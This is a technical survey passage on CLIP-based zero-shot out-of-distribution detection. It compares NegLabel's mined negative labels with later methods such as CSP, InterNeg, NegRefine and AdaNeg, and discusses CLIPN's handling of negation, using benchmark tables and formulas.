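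NegLabel also works with other vision-language models with the same settings. Average FPR95 is 23.63% with AltCLIP, 33.10% with GroupViT and 39.66% with ALIGN. Within the CLIP family, it ranges from 30.70% for a small model to 24.81% for a large one. With 100 ImageNet classes as ID instead of 1,000, NegLabel's average FPR95 is 12.84%, compared with 32.58% for MCM.

### Why more words should help

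Jiang and colleagues offer a simple argument for using many negative labels. Suppose there are $M$ negative labels, each of which either matches an image or doesn't. An ID image matches each label with probability $p_1$, an outlier matches each with a higher probability $p_2$, and the matches are independent. The detector counts the matches and rejects images with too many.

The count follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in $M$ tosses of a biased coin, and for large $M$ this is close to a normal distribution. The formula for the error rate is then

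$$\text{FPR95} \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)} - \sqrt{M}\,(p_2-p_1)}{\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$, and 1.645 is the value for which this probability is 95%. Because $p_2$ is larger than $p_1$, FPR95 falls as $M$ grows.

For example, let $p_1$ be 1% and $p_2$ be 2%. With 1,000 labels, an ID image has 10 matches on average and an outlier has 20, with standard deviations of about 3.1 and 4.4. To accept 95% of ID images, the detector has to allow about 15 matches, so it also accepts roughly 14% of outliers. With 10,000 labels, the averages are 100 and 200, and the standard deviations are about 10 and 14. The threshold is then about 116 matches, and almost no outliers have that few. The difference between the averages grows in proportion to $M$, while the standard deviations grow only in proportion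 to $\sqrt{M}$.

The formula also supports NegMining, because a larger difference between $p_2$ and $p_1$ lowers FPR95 for any number of labels. NegMining tries to increase this difference by choosing words that ID images are unlikely to match.

### Why the improvement stops

The measured results don't follow the formula for long. The table compares mined labels with words picked at random from WordNet, averaged over the four outlier sets:

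| Negative labels | AUROC, mined | FPR95, mined | AUROC, random | FPR95, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 53.16% | 99.24% | 90.27% | 45.00% |
| 200 | 89.61% | 46.20% | 90.80% | 40.97% |
| 1,000 | 91.60% | 36.14% | 91.67% | 35.69% |
| 2,000 | 93.01% | 30.42% | 91.84% | 34.99% |
| 10,000 | 94.21% | 25.40% | 92.01% | 34.69% |
| 20,000 | 93.85% | 26.56% | 92.09% | 34.23% |
| 50,000 | 92.70% | 31.67% | 92.16% | 34.03% |

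From 1,000 to 10,000 mined labels, FPR95 falls by about 11 points instead of dropping to nearly zero, and after that it rises again.

One reason is that the labels aren't independent. Chen and colleagues note that "smartphone", "mobile phone" and "cellphone" all match the same images, so the second and third add almost no information. If 10,000 labels consisted of 1,000 sets of ten perfect synonyms, FPR95 in the example above would be 14%, the same as with 1,000 labels.

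The negative labels also aren't equally informative. CLIP can't connect words such as "metaphysics" with any particular kind of picture, and many other words name things that don't appear in the test images. These labels match ID images and outliers equally rarely.

Too many labels do harm because NegMining takes the words farthest from the ID names first, so every extension of the list adds words that are closer to them and raises $p_1$. Jiang and colleagues mention this rise as a limit of their argument, and Chen and colleagues built it into the formula. In their version, $p_1$ reaches $p_2$ once the list includes the whole dictionary, because the choice of words then no longer depends on the ID names. The best length lies between an empty list and the whole dictionary. If $p_1$ rises at a constant rate, the best length is one third of the dictionary, or about 23,000 words.

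In NegLabel's experiments, the best share was about 15%, or some 10,000 words, so the corrected theory predicts the shape of the curve correctly but not the position of the optimum. The theory also implies that a detector using the whole dictionary would do no better than chance. NegLabel's FPR95 with all the words is instead 33.91%, because the real score also uses the similarities with the ID names, which the theory leaves out.

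Another weakness of the formula is that it gives all ID images the same match rate, although a cluttered photograph matches more words than a plain one. Adding labels makes the estimate of each image's rate more precise, but if some ID images have a higher rate than some outliers, no number of labels will separate them.

Jiang and colleagues tested the kind of detector that the formula describes, which ignores the ID names and counts the negative labels with a similarity of at least 0.25. Its FPR95 was 3.47% on iNaturalist but 89.44% on Places, and 60.97% on average. The theory therefore nearly holds for the plants in iNaturalist but fails for the scenes in Places. It also doesn't cover the comparison between the negative labels and the ID names, which accounts for a good part of NegLabel's performance.

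The best number of labels also depends on the outliers. It is 2,000 for iNaturalist, with an FPR95 of 1.17%, and 10,000 for the other three sets. A user can't pick the best number without knowing the outliers in advance, but the results vary little between 5,000 and 20,000 labels.

In the first row of the table, 100 random words work about as well as MCM, but the 100 words that NegMining ranks highest are almost useless. According to Jiang and colleagues, these words are so far from everything that outliers don't match them either.

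The experiments with groups confirm that the extreme ranks cause the problem, not the short length of the list. Each of the 100 groups also has 100 words, but they come from the full set of 10,000 mined labels. Using just one group gave an AUROC of 92.20% and an FPR95 of 36.58%, which is clearly better than using 100 random words. Mining is therefore useful for short lists too, provided that the words are sampled from a large mined set instead of taken from the very top of the ranking.

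Using more than 1,000 randomly chosen words improves detection only slightly. Random words are a sample of the whole dictionary, so as their number grows, FPR95 approaches the 33.91% obtained with the complete list. With 10,000 labels, mining lowers FPR95 by 9 points compared with random selection.

### The choice of dictionary

Both research groups also tried other sources of words. For each source, Jiang and colleagues mined 10,000 labels from 70,000 candidates. Chen and colleagues instead kept 15% of the candidates, so their number of labels varies with the size of the source.

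| Source | Candidates | AUROC | FPR95 | FPR95 on iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WordNet 2.0 | 70,000 | 94.21% | 25.40% | 1.91% |
| WordNet 3.0 (Chen and colleagues) | 121,000 | 93.53% | 29.19% | 2.18% |
| Large English word list (Chen and colleagues) | 319,000 | 92.71% | 32.12% | 6.23% |
| Sample of a large English word list (Jiang and colleagues) | 70,000 | 92.84% | 30.59% | 3.25% |
| Most common English words (Chen and colleagues) | 17,000 | 90.50% | 43.02% | 65.43% |
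| English Wikipedia titles (Jiang and colleagues) | 70,000 | 88.16% | 47.78% | 20.89% |
| French Wikipedia titles (Jiang and colleagues) | 70,000 | 88.46% | 54.65% | 47.18% |

Larger dictionaries do worse than WordNet 2.0, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the added synonyms and rare words. With Wikipedia titles, FPR95 is higher than MCM's 43.93%, so a user would do better with no negative labels at all. Most randomly sampled titles probably name people, places or works, and few of these describe what an ordinary photograph shows. Jiang and colleagues call the results with other sources reasonable and the method robust, even across languages, which is too generous for the Wikipedia titles.

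The most common English words work about as well as WordNet for scenes, with an FPR95 of 34.83% on Places compared with 35.59%. But they fail on iNaturalist, where FPR95 rises from 1.91% with WordNet to 65.43%. NegLabel's best result depends on WordNet's many names of plant species, such as "dwarf golden chinkapin", and a list of everyday words has few of these. The length of the list can't explain the failure, because 200 words mined from WordNet are enough for an FPR95 of 2.59% on iNaturalist.

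WordNet is also the source of ImageNet's own classes. Each ImageNet category corresponds to one WordNet synset, a set of nouns with the same meaning (*Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset*, 2024). The ID names and the negative labels in this test therefore come from the same dictionary, which may not be true for a user with a different list of classes. This shared source doesn't seem essential, since the large word list's FPR95 of about 31% is still far better than MCM's.

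The connection can also harm detection by producing negative labels that fit ID images. According to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the organisers chose the 1,000 classes so that none is a broader term for another, but a class may have subcategories that are not on the list. WordNet includes these subcategories, and any that pass the mining become negative labels.

Adjectives are useful mainly for textures. Chen and colleagues compared nouns and adjectives separately, using several templates at once. On Textures, FPR95 was 57.62% with nouns alone and 40.89% with adjectives alone, which makes sense because the categories in that dataset are themselves adjectives, such as "striped". On iNaturalist, it was 1.40% with nouns and 14.00% with adjectives. Using both gave the lowest average FPR95, 24.36%.

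### The template

The wording around each label matters as much as the mining. Jiang and colleagues tried eight templates, six of which are in this table:

| Template | AUROC | FPR95 | FPR95 on Textures |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nice [label]. | 94.21% | 25.40% | 43.56% |
| [label]. | 93.65% | 28.34% | 59.34% |
| A good photo of a [label]. | 92.33% | 32.65% | 61.90% |
| A photo of a [label]. | 91.34% | 36.78% | 72.11% |
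| A blurry photo of a [label]. | 88.68% | 46.64% | 71.70% |
| A dark photo of a [label]. | 86.50% | 54.00% | 86.91% |

Changing "A photo of a" to "The nice" lowers FPR95 by 11 points, slightly more than mining words instead of choosing them at random. Jiang and colleagues suggest two reasons. Neutral words that all the prompts share, such as "a photo of a", make the text vectors more alike, so NegMining is worse at separating near words from far ones. Positive words such as "nice" may also make outliers less similar to the ID names, while "dark" or "blurry" would do the opposite. The first reason fits the good result for the bare label. The second is more speculative, because the same adjective also precedes every negative label.

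Jiang and colleagues compared the eight templates on the standard test itself, so the best result, 25.40%, is probably a little optimistic. With the ordinary "A photo of a", NegLabel's FPR95 is 7 points lower than MCM's rather than 19. A better template might help MCM as well. Scoring images by their highest similarity to any ID name, with no softmax and no negative labels, gave an FPR95 of 61.25% in Jiang and colleagues' experiments, but Ming and colleagues had reported 69.08% on the same test. If the template explains this difference, part of NegLabel's lead over MCM comes from the word "nice" rather than the negative labels.

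## Which mined words do harm, and how do later methods choose better ones?

Later methods try to correct four faults in NegLabel's word list. Some negative labels fit images of the ID classes. The mining compares words with other words, but the detector compares words with images. Many outliers don't match any of the words well. The list also stays the same regardless of which images arrive. Most of these methods use NegLabel's results on the standard ImageNet test as their baseline, an FPR95 of 25.40% and an AUROC of 94.21%.

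### Negative labels that fit ID images

A mined word that fits images of an ID class is a false negative label. For example, "blue-eyed african daisy" can match a photograph of a daisy better than the class name does. Ansari and colleagues point out that CLIP tends to give specific names higher similarities than general ones, so a subcategory on the negative list can outscore its own ID class on images of that class.

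Proper nouns cause similar errors. One ImageNet photograph of a beach had a similarity of 0.275 with "beach", 0.306 with "tobago" and 0.315 with "costa rica", though it comes from neither place. CLIP's training data probably contains many beach pictures with these names in the captions.

Ansari and colleagues' method, NegRefine, filters out both kinds of label. It starts from about 8,500 negative labels mined by CSP, an extension of NegLabel that adds phrases such as "white creature" to the dictionary words. A language model then answers two questions about each label:

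1. Is the label a proper noun? If so, NegRefine removes it.
2. Is the label a subcategory of an ID name? The program asks this about the ten ID names closest to the label, and a single "yes" removes it.

The first question removed 1,749 labels, including "golden gate bridge", and the second removed 307, including "tandoor", a kind of stove. The researchers expect removing the proper nouns to do little harm, because an outlier that matches "tobago" should also match a general word like "island". They considered using WordNet's hierarchy to find subcategories, but it places "african daisy" beside "daisy" instead of below it.

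Filtering doesn't help when a negative label correctly describes something in the image. In a photograph of a bee on a flower, "tickseed sunflower" describes the flower and has a similarity of 0.319 to the image, while "bee" has 0.302. NegRefine therefore also tests whether adding an ID name to the negative label raises the similarity. Here, "bee and tickseed sunflower" has a similarity of 0.344, higher than the flower's name alone, which suggests that the picture contains a bee.

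For each image $x$, the program takes the five best-matching ID names and the five best-matching negative labels and forms all 25 combinations. Let $s_{ij}$ be the image's similarity to "ID name $i$ and negative label $j$", and $s_j$ its similarity to the negative label alone. The additional score is

$$S_{\text{MM}}(x) = \max_{i,j} \frac{e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}{e^{s_{ij}/\tau} + e^{s_j/\tau}}$$

and the final score is NegLabel's score plus $2\,S_{\text{MM}}$. With $\tau = 0.01$, the bee pair alone gives an $S_{\text{MM}}$ of 0.92.

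Ansari and colleagues expected an outlier's similarity to stay the same or fall when an ID name is added. In their example of an outlier, it rises by 0.016, which still gives an $S_{\text{MM}}$ of 0.83. The score separates outliers from ID images only because similarity usually rises more for ID images, by 0.062 and 0.048 in their other two examples.

The revised score needs a threshold of 2.85 to accept 95% of ID images. Since $2\,S_{\text{MM}}$ is at most 2, an image needs a NegLabel score of at least 0.85 to pass, compared with 0.91 under the old rule. The only ID images the new score can add are therefore those with NegLabel scores between 0.85 and 0.91, so much of its benefit must come from rejecting outliers that the old rule accepted.

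Ansari and colleagues excluded SUN, Places and Textures as outliers for ImageNet because so many images in those datasets show ImageNet classes. They kept iNaturalist and added three hand-checked outlier sets: OpenImage-O, NINCO and Clean. The table gives FPR95 on each.

| Method | iNaturalist | OpenImage-O | Clean | NINCO | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NegLabel | 1.91% | 28.62% | 41.22% | 68.70% | 35.11% |
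| CSP | 1.54% | 28.94% | 38.75% | 68.65% | 34.47% |
| CSP with filter | 1.28% | 24.93% | 35.37% | 65.93% | 31.88% |
| CSP with revised score | 1.74% | 26.23% | 35.26% | 63.57% | 31.70% |
| NegRefine (both) | 1.47% | 23.85% | 33.18% | 61.96% | 30.12% |

The filter and the score each lower the average FPR95 by almost 3 points. The filter's question about subcategories helps slightly more than its other question, although it removes less than a fifth as many labels. Four language models gave averages between 30.04% and 30.26%, so the choice of model hardly matters. The number of combinations matters more, since using only the best ID name and the best negative label gives an FPR95 of 36.86%, which is worse than unmodified CSP.

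This comparison includes only one dataset from the standard ImageNet test, iNaturalist, where NegRefine improves on CSP by less than 0.1 points, so its gain on the full test is unknown. NegRefine also helps little on easy tasks. With ImageNet-10 as ID and ImageNet-20 as outliers, its FPR95 is 3.89%, slightly worse than CSP's 3.30%.

### Correcting for false negatives without finding them

A detector could estimate the total effect of the false negatives on the score and subtract it, instead of identifying them one by one. In *Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models*, Peng, Lu and colleagues (2026) treat the dictionary as a mixture in which a share $\pi$ of the words fits some ID class and the remaining $1-\pi$ are true negatives.

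For a given image, each word contributes $e^{s/\tau}$ to the softmax, where $s$ is its similarity to the image. Let $A_{\text{all}}$ be the average contribution of all dictionary words, $A_{\text{false}}$ the average for the false negatives and $A_{\text{true}}$ the average for the true negatives. Then

$$A_{\text{all}} = \pi A_{\text{false}} + (1-\pi) A_{\text{true}}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad A_{\text{true}} = \frac{A_{\text{all}} - \pi A_{\text{false}}}{1-\pi}$$

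The corrected score uses this estimate in place of the raw negative labels. If $E$ is the total contribution of the ID names and $n$ the number of negative labels, it is

$$S(x) = \frac{E}{E + n A_{\text{true}}}$$

As an invented example, suppose that 10% of 100 words are false negatives. For a photograph of a dog, the false negatives contribute 410 each on average and the true negatives contribute 10 each, so the overall average is 50. If $E$ is 1,000, the uncorrected score is $1000/(1000 + 5000) \approx 0.17$. The correction recovers the true negatives' average of 10, which raises the score to $1000/(1000 + 1000) = 0.5$.

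The estimate rests on several assumptions:

- The share $\pi$ is known. Peng and colleagues set it to 0.5, since estimating it would take labelled data. This seems high, though a word counts as a false negative if it fits any one of the 1,000 classes.
- The sampled words represent the dictionary. The method does not draw them at random but takes the 12,000 words whose 100 nearest neighbours are closest to them.
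- Slightly altered ID names can stand in for the false negatives. The method adds a little random noise to the text vector of each ID name.
- The samples are large. Peng and colleagues prove that the expected error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size. But their bound also grows exponentially as the temperature falls. At 0.01 it is far too large to guarantee anything.

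The stand-ins are the weakest part. The noise typically changes a similarity by only about 0.001, so the supposed false negatives are almost identical to the ID names, and $A_{\text{false}}$ is approximately $E/K$ for $K$ ID names. Like NegLabel, the method divides its words into 100 groups and averages the scores. With 1,000 ID names and 120 words per group, which contribute $N$ in total, the corrected score of a group becomes

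$$S(x) \approx \frac{E}{0.88E + 2N}$$

NegLabel's score is $E/(E+N)$. Detection depends only on how the images are ranked, and both formulas rank them by the ratio of $N$ to $E$, so the correction barely changes the order within a group. It can have a larger effect only through the averaging over groups. This would also explain why the results hardly depend on the value of $\pi$.

Even so, Peng and colleagues report that FPR95 falls from 25.40% to 22.37% and AUROC rises from 94.21% to 94.52% on the standard ImageNet test. FPR95 falls most on Textures (43.56% to 38.67%) and SUN (20.53% to 16.90%). If the correction has little effect, the gain must come mainly from the choice of words. That would be surprising, because this choice ignores the ID names, and Jiang and colleagues got an FPR95 of 34.69% with 10,000 random words. Scoring the same 12,000 words with NegLabel's ordinary formula would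 show how much of the gain comes from the words and how much from the correction.

### Words chosen by the wrong distance

NegLabel chooses words that are far from the ID names, then rejects images based on their similarity to those words. Xu and colleagues object that CLIP is trained only to compare images with text, not words with each other, so words far from the ID names may still match ID images.

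Mined negative labels can make a detector mistake an in-distribution (ID) image for an outlier in two ways. In the first, a single negative label matches the image better than every ID name does. In the second, no single negative label does, but thousands of weak matches add up to more than the matches with the ID names. In one example of the second kind, the weakly matching labels included "genus lepidobotrys", "yellow-banded" and "dwarf golden chinkapin".

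Their method, InterNeg, measures the distance from images instead:

1. It averages the image vectors of 16 training images from each ID class.
2. For each class, it computes the distance between this average image and the class name.
3. It keeps a dictionary word only if the word is farther from every average image than the name of that class is.
4. From the remaining words, it takes the 2,000 with the largest total distance from all the average images.

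The third step matters most for false negatives. InterNeg discards "blue-eyed african daisy" if it is closer than "daisy" to the average daisy photograph, and this requires no information about which words are subcategories of others. The fourth step doesn't protect individual classes in this way, because a word can be far from most of the 1,000 average images and still close to one of them.

Replacing NegLabel's words with these lowers FPR95 from 25.40% to 24.12% and raises AUROC from 94.21% to 94.56%. The gain is small, even though the fault being corrected sounds fundamental. The comparison may understate the gain, because NegLabel needs 10,000 words for its result and has an FPR95 of 30.42% with 2,000. However, InterNeg uses 16,000 labelled ID images, while NegLabel uses none.

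Xu and colleagues still call their method zero-shot because it uses the images only to compute averages, not to train anything. They also argue, reasonably, that a user who knows the ID classes can usually find a few pictures of them. Four images per class are enough for most of the benefit of the complete method. But because the method uses images of the ID classes, a fair comparison would be with few-shot detectors.

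### Words that match too few outliers

Removing bad words still leaves many that are of little use, and it doesn't add the good ones that are missing. Zhang, Li and Wang (2026) found that many of the words mined from WordNet were meaningless. For *NegAS*, their method for detecting unknown objects within a picture, they asked a language model for names instead.

Chen and colleagues worked out what a better vocabulary would need. Their theory, which lets the match rate of ID images rise as the list grows, also gives the error at the best list length. Let $M$ be the number of candidate words and $q$ the average probability that an outlier matches one of them. If this probability is small and similar for all words, and ID images match almost none of the most distant words, their formula simplifies to

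$$\text{FPR50} \approx \Phi\left(-0.38\sqrt{Mq}\right)$$

FPR50 is the share of outliers accepted when the threshold accepts half of the ID images, and it is easier to analyze mathematically than FPR95. $Mq$ is the number of candidates that an average outlier matches. Rare words don't increase this number, and synonyms increase it without adding independent matches, so a useful new label has to match many outliers that the existing labels miss.

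Few dictionary words meet this condition, so Chen and colleagues made up their own labels. Each label in their conjugated semantic pool (CSP) covers things of many kinds that share a property, whereas a normal class name such as "wallet" covers things of one kind with varying properties. They combined each adjective in WordNet with one of 14 broad nouns to produce phrases such as "white creature", "valuable item" and "communal place". These phrases fit many possible outliers, and they group images differently from ordinary names, so their matches should be more independent.

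CSP has an FPR95 of 17.51% on the standard ImageNet test, 7.89 points lower than NegLabel, and an AUROC of 95.76%. Xu and colleagues list its results for each outlier set:

| Outlier set | FPR95, NegLabel | FPR95, CSP |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 1.91% | 1.54% |
| SUN | 20.53% | 13.66% |
| Places | 35.59% | 29.32% |
| Textures | 43.56% | 25.52% |
| Average | 25.40% | 17.51% |

More than half of the average gain comes from Textures, where adjectives had already worked better than nouns. The phrases can also become false negative labels. Ansari and colleagues found that one ImageNet photograph of a leaf-shaped necklace matched "pinnate-leaved item" slightly better than "necklace".

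### A few prototypes instead of thousands of words

Another approach to coverage uses far fewer labels but places them more carefully. Ding and Pang (2024), in *Zero-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection with Outlier Label Exposure*, condensed a list of 11,508 nouns into a small number of prototypes. A prototype is a vector that represents a whole group of similar names. Their method, OLE, works in three stages:

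1. It divides the text vectors of the nouns into 500 clusters and takes the centre of each as a prototype.
2. It keeps only the 50 prototypes farthest from the ID names.
3. It creates 150 more prototypes between these and the ID classes. To do so, it divides the ID names into five clusters, picks the 30 names at the edge of each, and mixes each one with its nearest outlier prototype. The ID name makes up a random share of the mixture, at most half.

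The third stage is meant to catch near outliers. The 50 distant prototypes leave a wide gap around the ID classes, and an outlier in that gap may be closer to an ID name than to any prototype. The mixtures fill part of the gap, though a point between two text vectors may not correspond to a real kind of object.

Ding and Pang added the prototypes to CLIPN, which already has a second text encoder trained on prompts that mean "no". They report these averages for the standard ImageNet test:

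| Version | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPN alone | 93.10% | 31.10% |
| All nouns, unprocessed | 91.82% | 35.60% |
| Cluster centres, without removing the close ones | 92.71% | 31.45% |
| Nouns far from the ID names, without clustering | 92.32% | 32.73% |
| Cluster centres far from the ID names | 94.23% | 26.51% |
| The same, plus the mixtures | 94.51% | 24.12% |

The unprocessed nouns make CLIPN worse, and neither clustering nor removal by itself is enough to offset this. Together they lower FPR95 by 4.6 points compared with CLIPN alone, and the mixtures lower it by another 2.4. The gain on near outliers is similar when CIFAR-10 is ID and CIFAR-100 supplies the outliers, with FPR95 falling from 21.92% to 16.94%. On ImageNet-O, whose outliers were chosen because they fool an ordinary classifier, FPR95 falls only from 54.30% to 52.55%.

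OLE's final FPR95 of 24.12% is slightly better than NegLabel's 25.40%, but we can infer little from this about which list of labels is better. OLE starts from CLIPN, which has had additional training. It also works under a stricter rule, since Ding and Pang removed every noun that was a class name in one of the outlier sets, while NegLabel can use such names if they are in WordNet.

### When the ID names are incomplete

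The methods above all take the ID names as given. In *ClusterMine*, Adaloglou, Asker and colleagues (2025) argue that these names may be missing, unreliable or too narrow. Their method chooses both the ID names and the negative labels from a dictionary, using unlabelled images of the ID classes.

ClusterMine first sorts the ID images into 4,000 clusters by visual similarity. CLIP then finds the best word for each image among about 79,000 nouns and adjectives from WordNet, and the most common word in a cluster becomes its name. Several clusters can have the same name. The cluster names serve as ID names, and all the remaining words become negative labels. Using the most common word keeps an odd word that fits only one image in a cluster from becoming an ID name.

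This procedure automatically keeps some false negatives out of the negative list. If a group of ID images matches "african daisy" best, that name goes on the ID list instead. For ImageNet, the method found about 1,500 names, including 76% of the official class names.

Most of Adaloglou and colleagues' experiments use a much larger version of CLIP and six outlier sets chosen for low overlap with ImageNet. In this setup, ClusterMine has an average FPR95 of 25.26%, compared with 35.22% for MCM and 35.31% for NegLabel with 40,000 negative labels. With its original 10,000 labels, NegLabel has 42.19%, worse than MCM. The number of ID names alone doesn't explain ClusterMine's advantage, because adding the 500 dictionary words closest to the official names slightly raised FPR95 for both MCM and a score that uses negative labels.

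Results are mixed with the smaller CLIP that is normally used. FPR95 on NINCO is 54.01%, better than NegLabel and NegRefine, but it is 18.01% on iNaturalist, where NegLabel has 1.91%, and 67.69% on Textures. The method also depends on a suitable dictionary. With a larger list of about 270,000 words that lacked many of the official names, AUROC on the larger CLIP fell from 94.56% to 92.90%. Adding the missing names raised it to 94.10%.

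ClusterMine therefore solves a different problem. It needs no class names but does need a large collection of images known to be ID, so it is not strictly zero-shot.

### Negative labels that change during the test

A fixed list has to cover every possible outlier in advance. In 2024, Yabin Zhang and Lei Zhang introduced AdaNeg, which instead learns from the images it receives. It starts with NegLabel's words and keeps a memory of test images that it classifies with high confidence. It uses these images to build additional negative vectors, which help to score later images. If many photographs of ferns arrive, the detector gradually builds vectors that represent ferns, even if no negative label describes them.

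AdaNeg has an average AUROC of 96.66% and an FPR95 of 18.92% on the standard ImageNet test, according to Xu and colleagues. This is much better than NegLabel, though CSP has a lower FPR95 without using any test images. AdaNeg's gains over NegLabel are largest on SUN and Textures. On Places, its FPR95 is only about 1 point lower, at 34.34%. In a manual check, most of the sampled Places images showed an ImageNet class, so some of the images that AdaNeg stores as outliers there are probably not outliers.

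InterNeg also has a second stage that adapts to the test images, using text vectors instead of stored images. It treats any image that scores below 0.35 as an outlier and constructs a matching text. To do this, it puts random vectors after the words "a photo of" and adjusts them to make the text encoder's output as similar as possible to the image. The result may not correspond to real words. InterNeg keeps it as a new negative label only if it passes the test used for dictionary words, which requires it to be farther from every average ID image than the class name is. It stores at most 2,000 of these labels.

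With both stages, InterNeg has an FPR95 of 14.04% and an AUROC of 97.43%. Xu and colleagues' experiments with the separate parts show that nearly all of the gain comes from adapting to the test images:

| Dictionary words | New labels from test images | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NegLabel's | none | 94.21% | 25.40% |
| InterNeg's | none | 94.56% | 24.12% |
| NegLabel's | filtered by distance between vectors of the same kind | 95.89% | 20.84% |
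| NegLabel's | filtered by image-to-text distance | 97.11% | 14.76% |
| InterNeg's | filtered by image-to-text distance | 97.43% | 14.04% |

Filtering the new labels by image-to-text distance lowers FPR95 by a further 6 points, compared with 1.3 points for dictionary words.

Two later methods also adapt the texts. *ANTS* (2025) adapts the negative texts during the test, using a multimodal language model, which can interpret images. In *Cross-modal Proxy Evolving for OOD Detection with Vision-Language Models* (2026), Tang, Liu and colleagues keep a collection of texts and a collection of images, and refine both during the test. They use the test images to guide the choice of new words from the dictionary. They report a 45.98% reduction in FPR95 on ImageNet compared with strong negative-label methods. This must be a relative reduction, because NegLabel's FPR95 is only 25.40%.

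### What adaptation changes

NegLabel gives an image the same score regardless of which images came before it, but an adaptive detector's score depends on those earlier images, so one mistake can lead to others. For example, if the detector wrongly rejects an unusual photograph of a husky and makes a negative label from it, that label will also match other huskies, and the detector may begin to reject them.

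The standard test favours adaptation because it reports results separately for each outlier set. A detector that adapts to one set at a time receives thousands of unlabelled examples of the outliers it has to reject, all from the same source, such as plants or textures. This is closer to outlier exposure than to zero-shot detection with a fixed list. A real system might encounter a few outliers of many different kinds, and what it learned from one would then be less useful for the next.

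It might also receive very few outliers of any kind. Suppose 1% of ID images score low enough to count as outliers. With 10,000 ID images, that makes 100 mistakes, which hardly matter if there are also 10,000 real outliers. If there are only ten, the mistakes outnumber the correctly flagged outliers by at least ten to one, and most of the new negative labels describe ID images.

Xu and colleagues tested this with ImageNet and SUN, varying the mixture from 100 outliers per ID image to 1,000 ID images per outlier. InterNeg did much better than AdaNeg at every mixture, which they attribute to its filter for new labels. Both methods adapt, so this comparison doesn't establish that adaptation is still worthwhile when outliers are rare. That would require a comparison with a fixed list such as CSP's. The most extreme mixtures contain only ten outliers, so each outlier accounts for 10 percentage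 points of FPR95.

The order of the images matters less. Across five random orders, InterNeg's AUROC on the standard test stayed between 97.38% and 97.51%. On near outliers it varied more, from 81.50% to 82.59%.

Adaptation also helps less with near outliers. On a test that combines NINCO with SSB-hard, another set of classes similar to ImageNet's, FPR95 is 69.45% for NegLabel, 67.51% for AdaNeg and 65.43% for InterNeg. An adaptive detector can learn only from outliers it already rejects with confidence, which seldom include near outliers.

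### Which gains are comparable?

The methods with results on the standard ImageNet test all use CLIP-B/16, but they differ in the information they receive:

| Method | AUROC | FPR95 | Needed besides ID names, CLIP and a word list |
|---|---|---|---|
| NegLabel | 94.21% | 25.40% | nothing |
| Debiased mining | 94.52% | 22.37% | nothing |
| CSP | 95.76% | 17.51% | 14 broad nouns |
| InterNeg, dictionary words only | 94.56% | 24.12% | 16 images per ID class |
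| OLE | 94.51% | 24.12% | CLIPN's additional training |
| AdaNeg | 96.66% | 18.92% | earlier test images |
| InterNeg, complete | 97.43% | 14.04% | earlier test images and 16 images per ID class |

Only debiased mining and CSP can be compared directly with NegLabel, and they lower FPR95 by 3.0 and 7.9 points, respectively. Peng and colleagues cite CSP and AdaNeg but omit them from their main results, where they describe their own method as the state of the art. CSP had already achieved a much lower FPR95 under the same conditions.

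CSP's advantage over NegLabel depends heavily on which outliers are tested. On Ansari and colleagues' four outlier sets, which contain few or no ImageNet classes, CSP's average FPR95 is only 0.6 points lower than NegLabel's. Filtering out proper nouns and subcategories lowers it by another 2.6 points, so removing harmful labels helped more on these sets than adding new ones.

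## How was CLIP taught to say "no" in CLIPN?

A negative label can reject an outlier only if it fits the image, so the detector depends on having the right labels. With negation, a detector could reject outliers using only the names of the in-distribution (ID) classes. For example, it could reject a photograph of a fern if the image matched "a photo without a dog" better than "a photo of a dog", and likewise for every other ID class. CLIP doesn't handle negation well enough for this, so Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *CLIPN for Zero-Shot OOD Detection*, added a second text encoder and trained it on prompts that mean "not this".

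### CLIP and the word "no"

Wang and colleagues demonstrate the fault by comparing each dog photograph in CIFAR-10 with four kinds of text, which describe a photo with a dog, with a cat, without a dog and without a cat. The "dog" and "no cat" texts are true of these photographs, so they should have the higher similarities. In ordinary CLIP, the similarities for all four kinds were mixed together. After CLIPN's training, the "dog" texts clearly stood out. They also report a lower similarity with the "no cat" texts, but this is presumably a slip for "no dog", since a lower similarity with a true description would count against the method. Fort and colleagues had found the same weakness in 2021, when putting "the opposite of" in front of each ID name made detection worse.

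Larger tests have since confirmed it. *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark called NegBench. In one of its tasks, a model chooses among four descriptions of an image, such as "This image includes a dog" or "This image does not include a cat". On photographs from VOC2007, a dataset with 20 kinds of object, CLIP was right 82% of the time when the correct description was affirmative and 3% of the time when it was negative. CLIP does worse than the 25% expected from guessing because the wrong options include descriptions like "This image does not include a dog" for a picture of a dog, which match the picture well because they contain the word "dog". Versions of CLIP with up to seven times as many parameters did no better.

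Newer models still have the problem. *Negation Through Affirmation* (Pokhrel, Anvekar and Sheshappanavar, 2026) reports these accuracies on NegBench's questions about COCO photographs. A mixed description states that one object is present and another is absent.

| Model | Affirmative answer | Negative answer | Mixed answer | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP | 69.1% | 6.8% | 39.3% | 39.3% |
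| CLIP trained on LAION-2B | 44.5% | 14.0% | 14.9% | 24.8% |
| OpenAI's CLIP, fine-tuned on negated captions | 73.1% | 33.2% | 54.7% | 54.2% |
| CLIP trained on LAION-2B, with a correction | 78.2% | 73.2% | 72.2% | 74.6% |

CLIPN starts from a CLIP trained on LAION-2B, a public collection of captioned images. SigLIP 2, a more recent model of the same type, has an overall accuracy of 25.1%. *NegVQA* (2025) tested 20 vision-language models on negated questions about images and also found significant limitations. Performance first fell and then rose as models got larger.

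The correction in the last row leaves both of CLIP's encoders unchanged and doesn't rely on them to process "no". A small program finds the negated words and the object described as absent. CLIP then measures how strongly the image suggests that object, and the correction lowers the description's score if this evidence exceeds a reference level fitted in advance. Accuracy rises to 82.4% when the correction also uses the competing answers.

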